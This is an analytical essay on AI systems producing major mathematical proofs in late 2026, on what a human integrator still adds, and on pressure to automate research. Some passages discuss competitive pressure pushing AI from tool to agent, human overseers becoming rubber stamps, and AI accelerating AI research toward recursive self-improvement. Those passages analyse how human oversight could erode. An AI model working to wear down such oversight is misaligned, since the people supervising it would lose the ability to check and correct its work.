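AI companies were involved in most of the cases. Anthropic published Schwartz's essay, OpenAI co-wrote the gluon paper, and people at DeepMind ran the systems for Vakil's and Ellenberg's groups. Ryu took a job at OpenAI a few months after the work on Nesterov's method. The results are still correct, but companies have a strong incentive to publicise the projects that went well.

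Measuring what the person added would take a controlled trial, but nobody gave the same problems to similar researchers without AI, or to the same AI without a researcher. Schwartz's two weeks is an actual time, but the year he compares it with is an estimate for a project he never carried out. The single prompt that reproduced Ryu's proof comes closest to removing the person, but it contained a hint.

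### The cases compared

The last column gives the researchers' own view of what they could have done without AI or, if they gave none, the record of earlier attempts.

| Case | Problem and framing | What the AI supplied | Who joined the parts | What went wrong | Time | Without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov's method | Nesterov's question; Jang and Ryu started with the smooth version | Many arguments, about 80% wrong, and the final proof | Jang and Ryu | A false side result | About 12 hours, then a few more days | Earlier attempts failed; the second part would have taken a day or two |
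| Round trips in a grid | Knuth's problem; Claude reframed it | A construction for odd m | Claude during the search, then Knuth | Lost results; Claude got stuck on even m | About an hour, plus Knuth's proof | Knuth had tried for several weeks |
| C-parameter | Schwartz | Calculations, figures and text | Schwartz | Needed close checking and over 110 drafts | Two weeks | Yes, in about a year |
| Card-order intervals | Five mathematicians | A program of about 50 lines | The mathematicians | The program led to a different result from the one they wanted | One night, then about three months to a paper | Nobody had seen the structure in 50 years |
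| Spheres in special spaces | Vakil and colleagues | A proof of a simple case, then details of the general one | Vakil and colleagues, prompted by the AI's first proof | No errors reported | Not stated | Vakil wasn't sure |

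## What changed when AI systems solved whole mathematical problems?

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began producing complete proofs of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. People had posed these problems and built most of the theory around them. Jang and Ryu had kept the whole problem in mind while a machine supplied the parts, but for some of the new proofs nobody did this.

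### How many problems fell

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). On 6 October, it released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Fortnow (2026, *Open No More*). On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow certain computations must be. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

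The release of 6 October alone included a faster way to multiply large matrices and a proof that computers with very little memory gain no extra power from random choices. Fortnow wrote the next day that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

The Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis both turned out to be true, so no counterexample could have settled them. It would be easier to play down what AI did if it were mainly good at finding counterexamples, because a long search can turn one up without anybody seeing how a theory fits together.

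A counterexample can also take a great deal of theory. OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture constructs exotic spheres, which GeekRadar describes as spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. Besides describing such a space, the proof has to rule out every possible smooth match, which no search can do one case at a time.

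Counting solved problems leaves out the failures. Fortnow noted that OpenAI's AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems given to it, so 372 successes imply more than 3,700 attempts.

### No human input

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. Given n on-off switches and a list of conditions that each involve three switches, the task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every method takes exponential time, meaning at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number c above zero.

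Both companies' algorithms take about 2^(rn) steps, where r is a constant times log log n/√(log n). As n grows, r shrinks towards zero, so it eventually drops below any fixed c and the hypothesis fails. But r shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant set to 1, r is still 1 for 65,536 switches, which is no better than trying every combination. It falls to 1/2 only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The result matters a lot to theorists, but the algorithms are too slow to be used on real puzzles.

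According to the provenance statement of *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens, or roughly ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then helped Claude improve the presentation.

OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) cites a *Science* report that OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent 10 days rewriting it. At Anthropic, AI models also wrote the Lean proof, and other copies of the same models compared it with the paper.

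"No human input" is a narrower claim than it seems. People had posed the problem 27 years earlier, the paper draws on 92 earlier works, and somebody presumably chose to have a model try it. But the AI had to decide for itself which arguments to keep and when to give up on an approach, as Jang and Ryu had done in their work on Nesterov's method. Two companies' models reached the same time bound on the same day, which also suggests that success didn't depend on one gifted person's guidance.

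### Problems that people had already mapped

The Unique Games Conjecture shows how much people can contribute without taking part in the proof. Khot stated it in 2002, and other researchers then spent years working out its consequences. One concerns Max Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known method always gets at least about 87.8 per cent of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT.

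OpenAI's release also contained proofs of the conjecture's main consequences that don't rely on the conjecture, according to messages from Dana Moshkovitz that Aaronson (2026) quotes. So the AI didn't just follow the approach people had planned, but it already had a list of results that people considered worth proving.

Moshkovitz, who had been struck by the proof's strange new code, also complained that the paper uses earlier work without discussing why it applies despite known impossibility results. An expert would want that explanation first, because those results show that an approach can't work under certain assumptions, and the reader needs to know which of them the new proof avoids. Lean accepted the proof, so it must avoid at least one, but the reader has to work out which.

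The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, is about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) announced a proof that its models had found on 18 October and put into Lean the next day. Mathematicians already knew that local smoothing would imply the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI's release on 6 October had included proofs of two versions of Kakeya, one in three dimensions and one in four. The local smoothing proof, found less than two weeks later, covers every dimension.

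This is a big step, but it is recognizable as one because people had already worked out which conjectures imply which others. Anyone choosing a target could see that local smoothing was near the top of that hierarchy. Much of the integrating in a mature field is already in its literature, and an AI that has learned the literature doesn't have to redo it.

### What did the integrating?

Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), though one prompt can start very different processes.

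Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account of one case from August. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands in total, and produced a new lower bound related to the hypothesis. The coordinating copy of Claude is the integrating mind here, if anything is, because it hands out the work and decides what to do with the answers.

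The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes a looser arrangement, in which isolated copies of Claude each develop approaches to a problem. One copy then summarises these approaches and passes the summary to further copies, which again work alone. The summariser has to judge what is worth passing on, but each later copy puts together its own proof.

An even simpler method is to run many separate attempts and use Lean to select one that works. If each attempt has only a 0.5 per cent chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have about a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Luck and filtering alone don't explain the results, however, because Lean can only select among finished proofs. In the attempt that worked, the AI system still had to identify which lemmas were failing and change the rest to fit.

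In the most interesting cases, an AI system clearly did the integrating, but the companies haven't disclosed enough to show whether one long chain of reasoning covered the whole problem or a coordinator assembled the proof from pieces. Anthropic's provenance statement for the 3-SAT algorithm leaves out whether one copy or many did the work, and how many earlier runs had failed. OpenAI published prompts and summaries for only ten of the October problems.

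This matters for the worry about agents because a swarm in which each member has only one piece of the problem is closer to Drexler's bounded services than a single mind with the whole problem is. But adding a coordinator again gives one part of the system access to the whole problem.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. If each whole number x were prime at random with probability 1/ln x, there would be about 78,630 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498, about 130 fewer. Roughly, the hypothesis is that the error in this estimate for primes up to N never gets much bigger than the square root of N, which is 1,000 when N is a million. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this the easiest version to understand.

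Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof in a four-page note and released about 17 million lines of Lean with it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the note, which shows fairly clearly who did what.

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for an easier, related problem that uses polynomials in place of whole numbers. The method builds a polynomial with a repeated zero at every point to be counted. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero m times, there are at most d/m points. Mathematicians test for repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was hard to see what could replace the repeated zeros.

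Alpöge was trying to combine two different ideas that appeared together in a toy version of the problem. He guided the work to the situation in number theory that resembled the toy version. This led him and Claude to try chains of "theta lifts", which carry information from one family of highly symmetric functions to another, with each link imitating a repeated zero. Claude then proposed using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a thousand links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

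The note's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI released a result related to Stepanov's method, to 16 November. OpenAI's AI supplied a starting point, and a person at another company saw what it might be useful for.

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have done this alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided it for months. Sumner, a non-mathematician, asked for much the same thing in August and didn't get a proof. That is weak support for Marcus's claim, because the model may have improved by November and had the October results to build on. A fair test would give the same model the same few weeks without Alpöge.

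Even so, the note suggests that a person made a real difference, and that the work of integrating shifted from Alpöge to Claude along the way. Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude increasingly kept track of the details that had to fit together, which were far too many for anyone to read. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. At ten minutes a page, reading them would take about 20 years of full-time work. If a lemma in the archive had turned out to be false, Alpöge would probably have needed Claude to find out what else depended on it.

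### Understanding a proof that already exists

A computer can check those 17 million lines much faster than a person could read them. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent proof checker accepted the full proof in under half an hour. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Checking the proof did not require understanding its new ideas, and the communities ended their announcement by looking forward to work that would help explain them.

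On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. The first was a human-readable proof, written with heavy AI help, that an idealised fluid without friction can break down in finite time. The second, a similar proof for fluids with friction, had a clear general strategy but still needed a proper write-up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was last because it existed only in Lean. Tao expected that digesting it would take some time, but pointed out that it at least had a human author to ask.

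People had started on it within hours. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into 14 components. In outline, one hard estimate keeps certain sums over primes below a ceiling on stretches of the number line that run from some number Y to Y^(3/2), for example from 10,000 to a million. These stretches can start as far out as one likes. If the hypothesis were false, the failure would show up in them. A known symmetry then completes the proof.

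Fourteen components are few enough to work with, much as Gorenstein could work with 16 steps. But nearly all the difficulty is in the one estimate, and its name doesn't explain why it holds. Alpöge's intuition is that mathematicians will simplify the argument massively, "likely immediately". Aaronson thinks it will probably take years before they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves.

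The 3-SAT result went much faster. Two days after the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted follow-up proofs, which were simpler but had weaker time bounds. Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's version rather than the original. Someone else had already noticed a consequence for another kind of computation.

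In late November, Siggy (2026) used graduate-level material to outline the argument in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a post on a general-interest blog. Siggy has a doctorate in physics, not computer science. A week later, Cook (2026) reported a still simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

O'Donnell didn't find the algorithm, but stripping a proof down to its essentials requires knowing what each part is for. An integrator needs much the same knowledge to repair a proof when a lemma fails. A person can therefore become the integrating mind for a result after an AI has put it together.

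People have also checked human proofs without understanding them. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of an early manuscript of the switching lemma. His adviser then stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," he writes. He only really understood the lemma years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

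Fortnow's experience shows that a person can read one of the shorter AI proofs from beginning to end and still be unable to explain it. At first, people had not even read most of the October proofs all the way through. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently humans had understood almost none of them. The site that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper now has a label for how much of a paper people understand, and this paper's label is "Human understanding: some parts".

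The 3-SAT proof had the advantages of being short enough for an expert to analyze in a weekend or so and of refuting a hypothesis that hundreds of researchers already used. The Riemann proof has plenty of interested readers, but few people know even half of the mathematics it uses. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta, as Torres reports, that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

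### Is a solved problem the goal?

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They said this harms mathematics because a solved problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Thurston had held much the same view of what mathematics is for.

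Proofs used to be a good proxy for understanding. A person who proved a famous theorem had nearly always understood something new, so universities could encourage new understanding by rewarding proofs. Now a company can use AI to produce a proof without anyone gaining that understanding.

Tao (2026) had given the Navier–Stokes problem as an example a week earlier. Engineers and weather forecasters already model fluids well, so a solution would change little for them. The hope was that work on the problem would also lay the groundwork for the next advances in the field. Tao worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could "contaminate" the problem as a source of such advances. The readable proof for frictionless fluids in November is some evidence against this fear, because mathematicians were still working on the area and wrote up what they found.

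*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, goes further. It proposes defining a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from, and by that definition AI hasn't proved the Riemann hypothesis. This seems too strong. The Lean archive gives better grounds for believing the hypothesis than most journal papers give for their theorems, and it would be odd to say the question is still open.

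András Juhász, a topologist at Oxford, argues that the aim should be to enlarge knowledge, whoever finds it. He has a good case. Many papers in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis. Their theorems became unconditional on the day Lean finished checking the proof, and their authors can now drop the assumption without understanding the proof.

Before a mathematician can use the new methods on another problem, somebody has to extract them. To give that work more credit, Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof* that a new "motivated explanation" should earn the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have earned.

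Students at Caltech planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems for 40 hours. About two thousand mathematicians signed a letter against it. After Tao and a Caltech professor got the two sides talking, the organisers changed the task to finding new proofs of old results. One of the existing proofs on their list fills a 1963 issue of a journal, more than 250 pages. Under the new rules, some teams would also spend two months with mentors revising and writing up what they found.

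### Getting a result and understanding it

Juhász and the medallists disagree about what matters, but neither view implies that a person must find the proof. The claim that hard problems need a human integrator could mean two things, and the autumn's results affect them differently.

In mathematics, getting a result no longer always requires a person to hold the problem in mind. The 3-SAT algorithm is a counterexample, since the model found the core of it without guidance. A person may still make success more likely, as Alpöge probably did, or make it come sooner.

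The other claim is that people can understand the result only if a person integrates the parts. This has held up so far, but partly by definition, since people have to do their own understanding. It's less clear that a person has to produce the explanation. Fortnow notes that a reader who gets stuck can now ask an AI for help, and he thinks Claude writes up proofs better than the stronger OpenAI model that found many of them. An AI may soon be able to write the simpler proof as well, though each reader would still have to learn it.

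A result like the 3-SAT one also leaves work that requires understanding. Novaknown reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis or something stronger. Many of their theorems have the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem is hard". These theorems are still true, but they no longer give any reason to think the problem is hard. Somebody has to go through them and find out which problems are hard for another reason and which now have faster methods. As in the five-lemma example, changing one part means rechecking everything that used it, but here the rechecking extends across a whole field.

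### Fields without a proof checker

Yudkowsky had conceded in 2021 that theorem proving might be an exception to his worries, so the autumn's proofs don't settle much about the dangers of AI in other work. He still found the Riemann proof alarming. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI.

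That is probably the right dividing line for the human integrator too. Where a computer can score the answer, as it can for a faster program or a better chip layout, a company can run thousands of attempts and keep what works without anyone needing to follow the reasoning. The mathematical results are a weaker guide to work where tests capture less of what people want.

AI results in mathematics seem to be less reliable without exact checking. Aaronson observed in November that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed a retraction so far, while several without certificates had. Both groups came from the same period and often from the same models. OpenAI's models also failed on more than nine in ten of the problems they tried. A proof checker makes those failures harmless by rejecting wrong proofs. In a field like AI strategy, which has no such checker, some failures would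 come back as well-written reports, and a person would have to identify them.

The Lean check of the Riemann hypothesis also depended on work people had finished before the proof existed. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted, so everyone could agree on what counted as success. Nobody has written a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to be safe to use.

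## What does the person add, and cost, when the machine is faster and stronger?

In fields without a proof checker, somebody still has to read what the AI produces and decide what to do with it. AI doesn't make people read or think much faster, so as it improves, waiting for the person takes up a growing share of a project's time.

### The slowest step

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, gives the limit. Suppose integrating takes a fraction h of the work on a project, and everything else becomes s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

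1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a project would take a researcher 100 hours, 20 of them spent integrating, so h is 0.2. If AI does the other 80 hours of work ten times faster, that part takes 8 hours and the project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the researcher would still need 20 hours, so the project can be at most five times faster. Running several projects in parallel doesn't raise this limit, because each one still needs 20 hours from the researcher.

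Once the project is down to 28 hours, making the AI another ten times faster would save only about 7 hours, while halving the time spent integrating would save 10. So the better AI gets at supplying components, the more a researcher gains by handing over some of the integrating too.

In 2023, Wentworth roughly guessed that tools could plausibly double the speed of alignment research, or at the optimistic end make it five to ten times faster, if the most important thinking still passes through a person. By Amdahl's law, the speed can double even if integrating is nearly half of the work, but a tenfold gain requires it to be under a tenth. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested a good test for anyone who thinks a tool has tripled their output, which is to ask whether they would get more done in nine hours without it or in three hours with it.

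The formula assumes that integrating takes as long as it did before AI. It can take longer, because researchers now have to understand work they didn't do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that open-source developers in its early 2025 trial took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it was making them about 20 per cent faster. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, but called its new data very weak evidence of how much more. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

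Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same projects. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half their time, and every project still needed the same mix of code and other work, their code output could at most have doubled. People must therefore have changed what they work on, for example by running experiments they would once have skipped because the code took too long to write.

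Producing eight times as much code increases research output by much less than eight times. If code and other work are weighted equally and the other work got no faster, a standard economic formula gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8 times. Even that may be too high, because AI tends to write longer code and people now ask it for programs they barely need.

### Centaur chess

Amdahl's law treats the person as slow but necessary. In chess, the person eventually stopped being necessary.

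IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played six games in which each could consult a computer program. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. He later wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. People came to call teams of a human and a computer centaurs, after the half-human creatures of Greek myth.

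In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers. Kasparov credited their skill at getting the computers to look very deeply into positions. He concluded that weak players with a good way of working could beat strong players with a worse one. Cramton and Stephen could never have found most of their moves alone, so their win shows that people can integrate work they couldn't have produced.

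In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (first published in 2016), Gwern Branwen describes how the human role shrank in chess played with engines. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the engines and chose among their suggestions. Around 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing engine could exploit, including clicks on the wrong square. After that, people mostly prepared openings, looking for new moves that would suit their engine.

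Accounts differ on when people stopped improving on chess engines. Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle tournament, centaurs (humans playing with engines) won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42, though some of those centaurs may simply have had better computers. But on either account, people went on improving on the engines for about ten years or more after an engine had beaten the best human player.

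Research differs from chess in ways that favour the person. The rules of chess fix what counts as winning, every game produces a clear result, and an engine can play itself millions of times to find out which moves work. A winning move counts even if nobody understands it. A researcher has to decide what is worth finding out, may wait years to learn whether that was a good choice, and often can't use a result that nobody understands. Proving a stated theorem in Lean is much closer to chess. Chess players probably come closest to choosing a framing when they prepare an opening, which is the job people kept the longest.

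### When the AI is the stronger partner

Researchers have run similar comparisons on many tasks besides chess. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone and the two did together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

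| What the combination was compared with | Tasks included | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI alone | All | −0.23 |
| The better of people or AI alone | Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of people or AI alone | Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| The better of people or AI alone | Those where people were stronger | +0.46 |
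| The better of people or AI alone | Those where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger partner did better alone than the two did together. Creative tasks showed a gain, but it could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 measurements came from them. The difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant, however.

Two tasks from one of these experiments show how much it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When identifying birds in pictures, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent.

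A person improves on the AI only if they overrule it mostly when it is wrong. Suppose the AI judges 100 hotel reviews and gets 73 right, and a person overrules it on 20. If the AI was wrong on 8 of those and right on 12, the person gains 8 correct answers and loses 12, leaving 69. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI, which would explain both results.

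In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. This role looks much like the integrator's, but most of the tasks were single judgments with nothing to integrate. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, as a researcher does when handing out lemmas. These combinations did slightly better than the stronger partner, by 0.22, with an uncertainty range of −0.42 to +0.87.

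The analysis also left out tasks that either people or AI couldn't attempt alone. Research may contain many such tasks, and combining people with AI has the most to offer there. The AI systems all date from 2023 or earlier, so AI will since have become better than people at many tasks, and combinations did worst where the AI was stronger.

### Learning when to trust it

People may have done badly partly because they had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same studies and found that a typical one gave participants a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice beforehand, and didn't show them the correct answers afterwards. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people found out whether they had been right.

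With feedback, the person and AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two, by 0.12, and without it they did 0.17 worse. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers: together they did 0.31 worse than the stronger partner without feedback and 0.30 better with it, though the second estimate is uncertain. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people need some experience of being wrong before they can tell which explanations to believe.

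No study in the set randomly assigned some people to get feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments to settle this. If feedback does explain the difference, a mathematician using Lean is in a good position because she learns within minutes whether a proof works, but a researcher combining arguments about AI strategy might work for years without finding out which of the AI's explanations were worth believing.

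People can also contribute without making the final decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. Doctors and models tend to make different mistakes, so pooling their answers cancels out some of the mistakes, and a doctor who is less accurate than the AI can still improve the group's answer. But a formula combines the answers, so nobody in the group is the integrating mind. The method also needs answers that a formula can pool, such as the name of a disease, and two framings of a problem would be hard to average.

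### A trial with no AI-only group

Many reports that AI and people work well together compare the pair only with people. One example is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. For the other half, an AI scored the mammograms for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores.

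Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. In earlier results from the trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

The trial is strong evidence for adding AI to radiologists, but it can't show what the radiologists added to the AI, because no group had AI alone. Its results fit a case where the AI alone would have found 75 per cent of the cancers with the same number of false alarms, which would mean the radiologists helped a great deal. They also fit a case where it would have found 85 per cent, which would mean the radiologists were overruling it when they shouldn't have.

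It was reasonable not to include such a group, since few women would want an untested machine to make the final decision. But without that comparison, a successful trial of people with AI is no evidence that the people should stay. The research projects described earlier, such as Schwartz's physics paper, also lack this comparison.

### Would anyone keep the slower arrangement?

If a person still improves the work, somebody has to decide whether the improvement is worth the wait. In the 100-hour project, an AI that did everything ten times faster would finish in 10 hours, compared with 28 with a human integrator. At a hundred times faster, it would finish in one hour, compared with nearly 21. The researcher's share of the work is the same in both cases, but including the researcher makes the project take under three times as long in the first case and about twenty times as long in the second.

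Gwern wrote the essay on tools and agents to argue against a proposal Karnofsky made in 2011 and 2012. Karnofsky hoped advanced AI would work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and shows it to the driver. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky argued that programmers could nearly always separate the two steps and leave out the second.

Gwern's essay gives two reasons to expect the second step to come back. The first is Amdahl's law applied to business. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a firm's high-speed trading, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, while a rival without a supervisor can. The second is that customers want the result more than the advice, just as they would rather have a car take them somewhere than get excellent directions.

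Gwern's other reason is that agents should be better even at answering questions. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem or which experiment to run next will learn more from the same resources. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than one of fixed size, and an AI that decides when to give up on a lemma saves effort in the same way. Gwern also argues that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to only answer. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and whether agents will learn this is a large part of what worries AI safety researchers.

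One reply is that training a model to predict a fixed body of text supplies most of its intelligence, so agents may end up as a thin layer on top of a very capable tool. This argument looks weaker than it did a few years ago, because reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and gets a reward for success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even a thin layer would be enough to take over the person's job, and companies are trying to add it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they are doing so because agents make business sense and users want them.

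The pressure to automate falls on the work that cyborgism reserves for people. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a 2023 introduction to the approach, lists this work as agency, planning and goal-formation. If Gwern is right, competitors gain most by automating agency and planning. *The Compleat Cybornaut* expects people to use models well if they have the right training and equipment. The need for training is a real disadvantage, because a company can start another thousand copies of a model in a morning but needs much longer to train someone to steer one well.

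Gwern accepts that laws, fear of a rare disaster and worry about many systems failing at once could slow the change. These reasons are strongest where one mistake could be terrible, and a company might well accept 28 hours instead of 10 for work on whether its next model is safe. But keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee that they still decide anything. Gwern's example is the American drone programme, where the air force struggled to find enough pilots and the people overseeing the drones were slowly becoming rubber stamps. A researcher who has an hour to approve a week of AI work is in a similar position, and is probably also losing the skills needed to review it properly.

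### Anthropic's speed-up

In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up a whole company's research. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

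The estimate is rough. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

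Still, it was more than many well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Four days later Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

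People could still be integrating the work after a doubling, because Amdahl's law allows one even if nearly half the old work still goes through a person. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to keep a person at the centre. If human judgment were about to become the slowest step, the gains should soon start to shrink. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how closely METR looked at human judgment. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal figures and forecast that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027.

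### What faster research may not speed up

AI companies also plan to use this kind of acceleration for safety, by having AI do alignment research. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, objects to the most ambitious version of this plan. That version assumes that alignment research is slow mainly because researchers aren't capable enough, so it will speed up by itself as AI improves and the risks grow. Some forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that the main barriers are structural, and that useful progress depends on building up institutions that can use the research.

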